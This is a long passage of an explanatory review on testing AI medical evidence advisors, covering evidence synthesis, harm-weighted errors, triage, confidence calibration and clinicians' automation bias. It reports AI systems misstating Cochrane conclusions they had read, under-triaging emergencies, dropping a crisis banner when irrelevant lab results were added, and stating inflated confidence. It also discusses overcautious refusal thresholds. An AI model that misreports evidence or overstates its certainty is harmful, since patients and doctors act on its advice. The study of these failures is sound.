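Many questions have no Cochrane review, and for those the score with the review blocked is the better guide. Where a review does exist, blocking it is artificial, because a patient would want the advisor to find it.

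With access to the review blocked, o3-deep-research wrote about 30 statements per answer, which covered about 3 of the 10 or 11 facts in the reviewers' conclusions. The review supported around 45% of the statements, contradicted 6%, and did neither for the rest.

The consumer products did poorly even though they could reach the reviews. At least one statement contradicted the review in 56% of Google AI Overview's answers and in 51% of OpenEvidence's. The 51% makes OpenEvidence look less accurate than it was, because its answers averaged nearly 30 statements and only 3% of those were contradictions. A contradiction matters more if it concerns the main result than if it concerns a detail, but the score counts both equally. OpenEvidence's omissions seem more worrying, because it left out almost half of the reviewers' conclusions.

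Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs to find out where the errors occurred. They found synthesis failures in 18 and search or selection failures in 6. Some agents had read the Cochrane review, including its conclusion of "very uncertain", and still wrote that the treatment worked. The sample is small, and the counts probably understate the search failures, because someone reading a log can easily overlook a trial the agent never found. DeepEvidence's results suggest that agents miss many trials. Still, better search alone would not have fixed the agents that misreported a review they had already read.

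Newer models do better. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with the reviews blocked, while the next model reached 0.324. This test used a different set of 185 reviews, published between July 2025 and September 2026, so the rise from 0.337 is an inexact measure of progress. The training data for some of the newest models may also have included the earlier reviews.

An F1 of 0.411 is probably less bad than it looks, because the benchmark counts a true statement as unsupported if the review doesn't contain it. For example, an advisor loses points for adding a correct fact about side effects from another source. If every unsupported statement from o3-deep-research were true and counted in its favour, its precision would rise from 0.44 to about 0.88. Its real precision is somewhere between those two figures, but nobody knows where.

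This objection doesn't apply to recall, but the comparison with Cochrane is demanding in other ways. Cochrane reviewers can spend more than two years on a review and can read papers behind paywalls, while the test's paper search covered only open-access articles. The benchmark also has no human baseline. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the team submitted them as answers, which shows that the scoring works. But a second group of good reviewers might well emphasize different things, so we don't know what they would score.

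The benchmark is also easier than real use in one respect, since its questions arrive already framed in the PICO form.

### NOHARM: what bad advice could do to a patient

SciConBench counts an omitted danger the same as any other omitted detail. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, weighted errors by the harm they could cause. They based their 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. They changed details to protect the patients' privacy.

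For each case, the team listed things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. The lists contained 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians from a panel of 29 scored each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a doctor should take the action, and a score of 3 or less meant a doctor should not. The further a score was from the middle, the more severe the potential harm from getting that action wrong. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counted as potentially severe harm, but only if all three raters agreed on that severity. Software then compared each system's written advice with the list.

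The team tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A user who follows every link in an answer and confirms every sentence will find none of them. To notice an omission, she would have to know what a complete answer contains, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the advisor.

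Some of these omissions may be artefacts, because the strict grading software often scored an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions, severe or not, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may leave to the doctor who asked. Wu and colleagues caution that their rates apply to these cases and this scoring and do not measure what happens to patients, since a real doctor would usually add things that the advice left out. But a patient using a chatbot at home might not fill those gaps.

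Fitting advice to a person can go wrong. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was reasonable to try again cautiously, with protective drugs and a slower infusion, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. In the benchmark, this counts as the weaker answer. Preferences should matter when the options are close, as in the 3% example above. Here the physicians thought the options were not close, and Gemini gave her wishes too much weight given the danger.

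The team also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. This is a concern for products that connect to medical records, because most details in those records are irrelevant to any given question.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best-known test of a consumer product assessed the advice it gave people, not its use of the research literature. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues examined triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants that changed details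 such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

The headline result was that in 52% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. Of the people who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor.

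The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses to two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the system made no such errors in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17%. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked, so it is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

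In one of the asthma answers, the system correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then noted that he could still speak in full sentences and recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Checking each statement against the medical literature might have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the step from the facts to the advice.

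OpenAI disputed the study's method. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a spokesperson said that people are meant to ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions and give it more context, instead of getting one response to one scenario. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that the company was still improving the product's safety before a wider release. The wider release came in July.

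Part of this complaint has independent support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the original prompt forced the system to pick a letter and forbade clarifying questions. They tested five other models on their own asthma case. Three models each chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely.

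But when the same team used the original vignettes with six models, the pattern reversed. Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes was 17% with the original prompt and 50% with free-text answers. In every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day. The scale had no letter for that advice, and the graders scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". It is debatable whether same-day advice is good enough for a worsening asthma attack at 9 p.m. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, so their results cast doubt on the 52% but don't provide a better estimate.

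Later general-purpose chatbots have also missed urgent cases, though less often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5 and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

A less publicized result from Ramaswamy and colleagues may be more relevant to an advisor that reads medical records. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

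## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Users cannot see most of these errors in the finished answer. They could still guard against them if the advisor's stated confidence matched how likely it was to be right. In current models the match is only rough, and a single confidence figure can mean several different things.

### Three meanings of "90% confident"

Suppose the advisor tells the woman with the clot that it is 90% confident she should stay on the lower dose. This may mean that there is a 10% chance it has misread the evidence, for instance by missing a trial. It may mean that the trials themselves leave a 10% chance that the lower dose would do her more harm than good. Or it may mean that nine out of ten people with her records would choose the lower dose once they understood the risks.

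GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), guideline panels make a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. A strong recommendation generally requires high or moderate certainty of evidence, but that certainty isn't enough. If good trials show that a cancer drug prolongs life but is severely toxic, the choice depends on the patient. Panels occasionally make a strong recommendation on poor evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes one such case, in which a treatment might save someone's life and has tolerable side effects. The panel would have little to regret if the treatment didn't work.

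Neither rating covers the chance that the advisor has misread something. In 2021, for example, an advisor could rightly have been 95% confident that the benefit of warfarin for people with both atrial fibrillation and a scarred liver was very uncertain. Lowering the 95% because the evidence was poor would have been a mistake, since the statement already accounted for that.

The woman with the clot would respond differently to each kind of doubt. If the advisor may have missed a trial, she can ask another person or system to look. If the trials are poor, a second search won't help her. If the choice turns on her values, she needs to think about how much she fears a bleed compared with a clot. Three statements would therefore help her more than one number. The advisor could tell her that it is fairly sure it found the relevant trials, that they provide little evidence about people who have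 had a stomach bleed, and that the choice depends on which risk she fears more.

### Measuring calibration

Most calibration tests consider only the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations with 90% stated confidence in each, and experts who check them against the evidence find that 75 are right. Users who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 wrong recommendations but get 25.

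Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap for advisors whose confidence varies. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The example has only one group, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated advisor scores 0.

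The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each of the 75 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 25 wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 0.21, and nearly all of it comes from the confident errors.

ECE has a serious blind spot. If the same advisor stated 75% confidence in everything, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but users still couldn't tell which recommendations to doubt. A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three advisors below all get 75 out of 100 right:

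| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% every time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 60% for the other 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |

Only the last advisor helps a user decide what to double-check.

This problem occurs in real tests. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, studied small AI research agents that search before they answer. After ordinary training for accuracy, the agents had a very poor average ECE of 0.518. A standard correction that rescales the confidence figures reduced the ECE to 0.151, but the AUC was only 0.54, and the Brier score of 0.249 was almost the same as the 0.25 an agent would get by stating 50% confidence in every answer. The team's own method, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones during training, had a slightly worse ECE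 of 0.178 but a much better AUC of 0.71.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested this and other methods on up to 20 models, using 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. When asked, most models gave the same few high numbers whether they were right or wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews the medical literature and attributes overconfidence to the training that makes models useful, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence more.

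Xu's team found that agents gave better-calibrated confidence estimates after their last search but before writing the answer than they did after writing it. A product that asks an agent for its confidence after the report is finished may therefore get a less well-calibrated estimate.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence in every model tested, although for GPT-4o the Brier scores were close (0.09 and 0.10). But Müller and colleagues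 found that in many of their models, training to follow instructions had pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, so this confidence figure hardly varied. The problem was worse on questions that took several steps of reasoning, as a treatment decision does.

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter whose probability can be looked up, but a recommendation several paragraphs long is not. Multiplying the probabilities of all its words doesn't work, because even if each of 300 words had a probability of 99%, the product would be about 5%, and a long correct answer could look less reliable than a short wrong one.

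The last method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten runs recommend the lower dose, the confidence is 80%. Müller and colleagues found only this method to be well calibrated, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. If all ten runs find the same retracted trial, they will agree on the wrong advice. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used clinical problems on which models do badly, and leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident even by this method.

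Someone also has to decide which answers agree, which is easy when the answers are letters or numbers but harder when they are reports. "Carry on at the lower dose" and "carry on, but ask your doctor about the dose" might or might not count as the same advice. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, which could be expensive for a service that reads dozens of papers per question.

### How well current models do

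In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
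| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a more accurate model's stated confidence isn't always more trustworthy. A model that was always right but stated 90% confidence would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, so an ECE of 0.10 doesn't imply confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

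These models are already old. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which isn't specifically medical, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.213 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this improvement comes from the newer models getting more answers right. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, though a human tester still had the lowest.

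Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models from six companies on reading a pile of invented financial documents and citing the relevant ones, which is much harder than answering exam questions. Each model had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported the answer. Sánchez writes that the models' stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. In a separate, easier quiz on reading charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of about 98% and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was also about 98%, but it was right only 84% of the time, a gap close to the one in the worked example.

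In the document test, adding irrelevant files made every model less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 68%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89% to 78%. An advisor that searches the whole medical literature has far more irrelevant material to sort through. But the test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that some conclusions depended on how the grader scored answers. The test also covered finance, not medicine, so its results are only suggestive for medical advice.

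Badly calibrated confidence figures can still be useful if they rank answers well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high overall, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. Some of the excess probably came from the selection method, because choosing problems by their estimated chances favours overestimates. When the ranking is sound, a company can correct the numbers, for example by displaying 75% whenever the model states 90%. The company needs a large set of questions with known answers to work out the correction.

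Models seem worse at stating the certainty of the evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified the quality of evidence in systematic reviews only 38.8% of the time, and did especially badly when the right answer was that there was no evidence. This fits the overstated certainty found in SciConBench.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 smaller, openly available models to sort medical claims into four grades of evidence strength. The typical model got 22% right, slightly worse than guessing. A simple statistical classifier using the models' internal activity got 47% right, which suggests that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect. But much of that information came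 from the wording of the claims, and it didn't carry over to new topics.

The 22% is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's automatic risk-of-bias score compared with those of other trials in the database. The models saw only the claim, usually one sentence, and a Cochrane reviewer given the same information might not have done much better.

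### How readers interpret confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated advisor would help little if readers misunderstood it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants could not see the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used to measure its confidence.

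The three models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. When people judged the answers by reading the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this effect may not generalize, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, and people used to better performance would guess too high.

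The effect of length is more worrying for research reports. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The median length of the long explanations was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and a report from an AI evidence advisor can be many times longer.

People trusted an answer most if it began "I am sure", less if it began "I am somewhat sure", and least if it began "I am not sure". To simulate a model whose wording always matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. People's judgments of the answers improved, but they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A patient who learns that advice is doubtful is in a similar position, unless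 they can ask someone else.

Showing users a chatbot's uncertainty in more detail doesn't seem to help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight hard medical questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

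Some displays of confidence made things worse. Shading the words raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. People who saw a score for each step clicked the links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, and also did fewer web searches. Perhaps the scores made the answer look already checked. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select for well-calibrated scores, and models are often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more.

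Other studies disagree about the effect of wording. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes, and generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it wrote tentatively. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But another chatbot wrote the answers, and their tone varied along with their accuracy and disclaimers, so the study can't isolate the effect of tone. Steyvers's experiment is better evidence because it put the doubt in the first few words and varied it systematically. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Villavicencio and colleagues cite, found something similar. "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal "there is an uncertainty" did.

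*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence, with an average of 151 participants.

### When an advisor should decline to answer

An advisor can also give advice only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is called selective answering. Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

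A model that withholds uncertain answers to avoid errors can also withhold many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. Their figures fit best if the 5% is a share of all questions asked. In that case, out of 100 users with one question each, 36 would get a right answer, 5 would get a wrong one, and 59 would get none, including 39 whose answer would have been right. About 12% of the answers given would still be wrong.

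With an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, the model would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95, which no current method reaches on questions like these.

The best threshold depends on what happens to people who get no answer. Suppose that right advice does an amount of good G, wrong advice does an amount of harm L, and going without advice costs the user R. If the advice has a probability p of being right, answering is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −R. The advisor should therefore answer when

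p > (L − R) / (L + G)

If wrong advice does nine times as much harm as right advice does good, we can set L = 9 and G = 1. A user who can see a doctor tomorrow loses almost nothing from a refusal, so R is 0 and the threshold is 90%. For a user with no doctor, who would otherwise guess or do nothing, R might be 4, and the threshold falls to 50%.

A single cautious threshold therefore hurts the people with the fewest alternatives, including the adults in KFF's poll who turned to chatbots because they had trouble affording or getting care. An advisor could ask whether the user can see a doctor soon and when the decision has to be made. The formula also assumes that p is accurate. If advice given with 90% confidence is right only 75% of the time, a 90% threshold lets through much more bad advice than the designer intended.

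An advisor has options besides refusing and recommending. Yona and colleagues propose that models answer but express their doubt, and Steyvers's results suggest readers would notice it. An advisor could also tell the woman with the clot what the trials found and that they excluded people like her, but leave the recommendation to her doctor in five weeks. Waiting would probably do her little harm, since she already has the drug and can keep taking it until then.

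Companies may be reluctant to build advisors that decline to answer, and common ways of scoring models also discourage declining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if a test scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, guessing is always the better strategy. A model trained or selected on such tests will tend to guess.

### Rare conditions

An advisor can be perfectly calibrated on average but still badly overconfident about rare conditions. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence, 950 about common conditions and 50 about rare ones. If it gets 874 of the common questions right (92%) and 26 of the rare ones (52%), its overall accuracy is exactly 90%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0, even though it is right only about half the time on rare conditions.

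*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* reports that GPT-5 and an older model were both less accurate on seldom-cited systematic reviews, and reviews of rare diseases probably get fewer citations. Boie and colleagues found that the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of at least about 0.02 by chance, but chance wouldn't explain 0.141.

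Some methods come with a guarantee that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold by measuring errors on a set of questions with known answers and adding a margin for chance. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so the error rate can still exceed the limit for a small group of them. It also fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the set. It may not cover the woman with the clot, because although clots and stomach bleeds are both common, few test questions will combine them with her age and drug history.

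Testing rare conditions separately would help, but there may be too few questions with known answers. If a disease has only ten such questions, an advisor that states 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time still has about a 24% chance of answering nine or ten correctly, which would make it look well calibrated.

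## Why clinicians accept wrong advice from software

If an advisor's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, someone who knows medicine, such as a clinician, has to catch them. But clinicians often accept wrong advice from software, even when the correct information is readily available.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital case in which a patient was supposed to get Dilantin, a drug for seizures, but the screen on the automated medicine cabinet showed diltiazem, which slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, which was correct, but trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

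### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias takes two forms. The nurse made an error of commission, which is acting on wrong output. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Both terms come from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes them from a definition by Mosier and colleagues.

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, another paper on hiring, describes a flight simulator study in which crews were as prone to the bias as people who decided alone. In a different simulator study, responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, which suggests that it depends partly on effort.

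Automation bias can affect even people who have only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the software's answer is hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found this in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them from health care. Researchers had thought that the bias only affected people with several tasks at once, such as a pilot who trusts the autopilot while attending to the radio and may then miss a fault in the autopilot. The finding matters for AI evidence advisors because a summary of ten trials is much harder to verify than an altitude reading.

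In an earlier systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) examined what makes people more or less prone to automation bias. The evidence on experience was mixed, according to PSQH. Experienced people who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but people who are used to a technology may start to doubt their instincts and accept its advice.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from patient care in which a computer had wrongly labelled heart tracings as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Even so, the clinicians did better than participants in most of the experiments below.

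### What checking costs

In most studies of automation bias, it's hard to know what people would have done without the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem. In the study, 120 medical students in their final two years prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software flagged that drug for some patients. For others, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one, and for the rest it gave no alerts.

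| Student's error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Most students didn't check effectively, and they did much worse when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts.

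The same figures show why hospitals use such software. Correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios, and wrong alerts added about 86 per 100. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the software would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong in fewer than a third of scenarios. Even if students had fallen for every wrong alert and missed every danger it left out, the limit would be about 23%. But every scenario contained a dangerous drug, and most real prescriptions do not, so real alerts have fewer chances to help.

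*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports, from the experiment's logs, how much time students spent reading the drug reference. In the scenarios where they opened it, they read it for 34% of their time when they had no alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Students who read less made more errors.

Clinicians often have good reason to check software's advice less closely. Suppose a check takes two minutes and the software is wrong in one case out of 50. A clinician who checks everything then spends 100 minutes for each error found. Checking an AI evidence advisor may mean reading the original trials for an hour, which at the same error rate comes to 50 hours per error. Few doctors have that much time, so they may do the least checking where it is most needed.

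People can also check a source and still miss the problem. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the danger despite opening the page that described it, compared with 35% without alerts. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". If the woman with the clot brings her printout to her doctor, the doctor could open the right trial and still not notice that it excluded people with an earlier stomach bleed.

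The students' errors seem to have come from too little effort rather than overload. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no difference to automation bias, and in another analysis of the experiment, students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced less mental load than those who caught it. The question is still open, because Lyell and Coiera's review had linked the bias to high mental load.

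### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Students may know too little to resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, some of them very experienced. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

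| Radiologist's experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Among the inexperienced, accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. That drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the study can't separate the two because the radiologists never rated the images without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points, and the other 30 points of the drop came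 from the help right suggestions gave.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, José Daniel Sánchez (2026) adds that the study's readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The study is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't show how often they are.

In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The missing prompt seems to have shifted their attention away from the cancer, although nothing on the screen indicated that the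 breast was healthy. An AI evidence advisor that leaves out a risk could affect a doctor in the same way, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

In one recent experiment, training almost completely protected radiology residents from wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 residents on written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates cut the share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among residents in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among those in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

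The task probably explains much of the difference from Dratsch's results. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the reports already described what the images showed, so someone who knew the subject could see at a glance that the number was absurd. The advanced residents gave these estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5. Experience may therefore protect clinicians mainly by making errors quick to spot. That would be a problem for doctors who use OpenEvidence, since they often ask about fields other than their own.

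### Doctors with AI training and ChatGPT

These experiments tested alerts, ratings and risk estimates. A chatbot instead gives an argument, which a doctor can in principle follow and find fault with. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested whether doctors do this when they know about AI's weaknesses and are free to ignore its advice.

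Researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could use conventional resources and, if they wanted, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

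Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Participating physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top choice and their proposed next steps. A participant who adopted a planted error could therefore lose points on several of these items.

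The group that received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages cover all six vignettes. If the two groups did equally well on the three where both received sound advice, the whole difference came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. That is a serious loss of accuracy. Even so, physicians given flawed advice would still have named the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of those three cases, although some of them had never read the advice.

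The trial lacked two comparison groups. No physicians worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, as in Dratsch's study. There was also no group without the training. As José Daniel Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the training didn't prevent the effect, but doesn't show that the training was useless.

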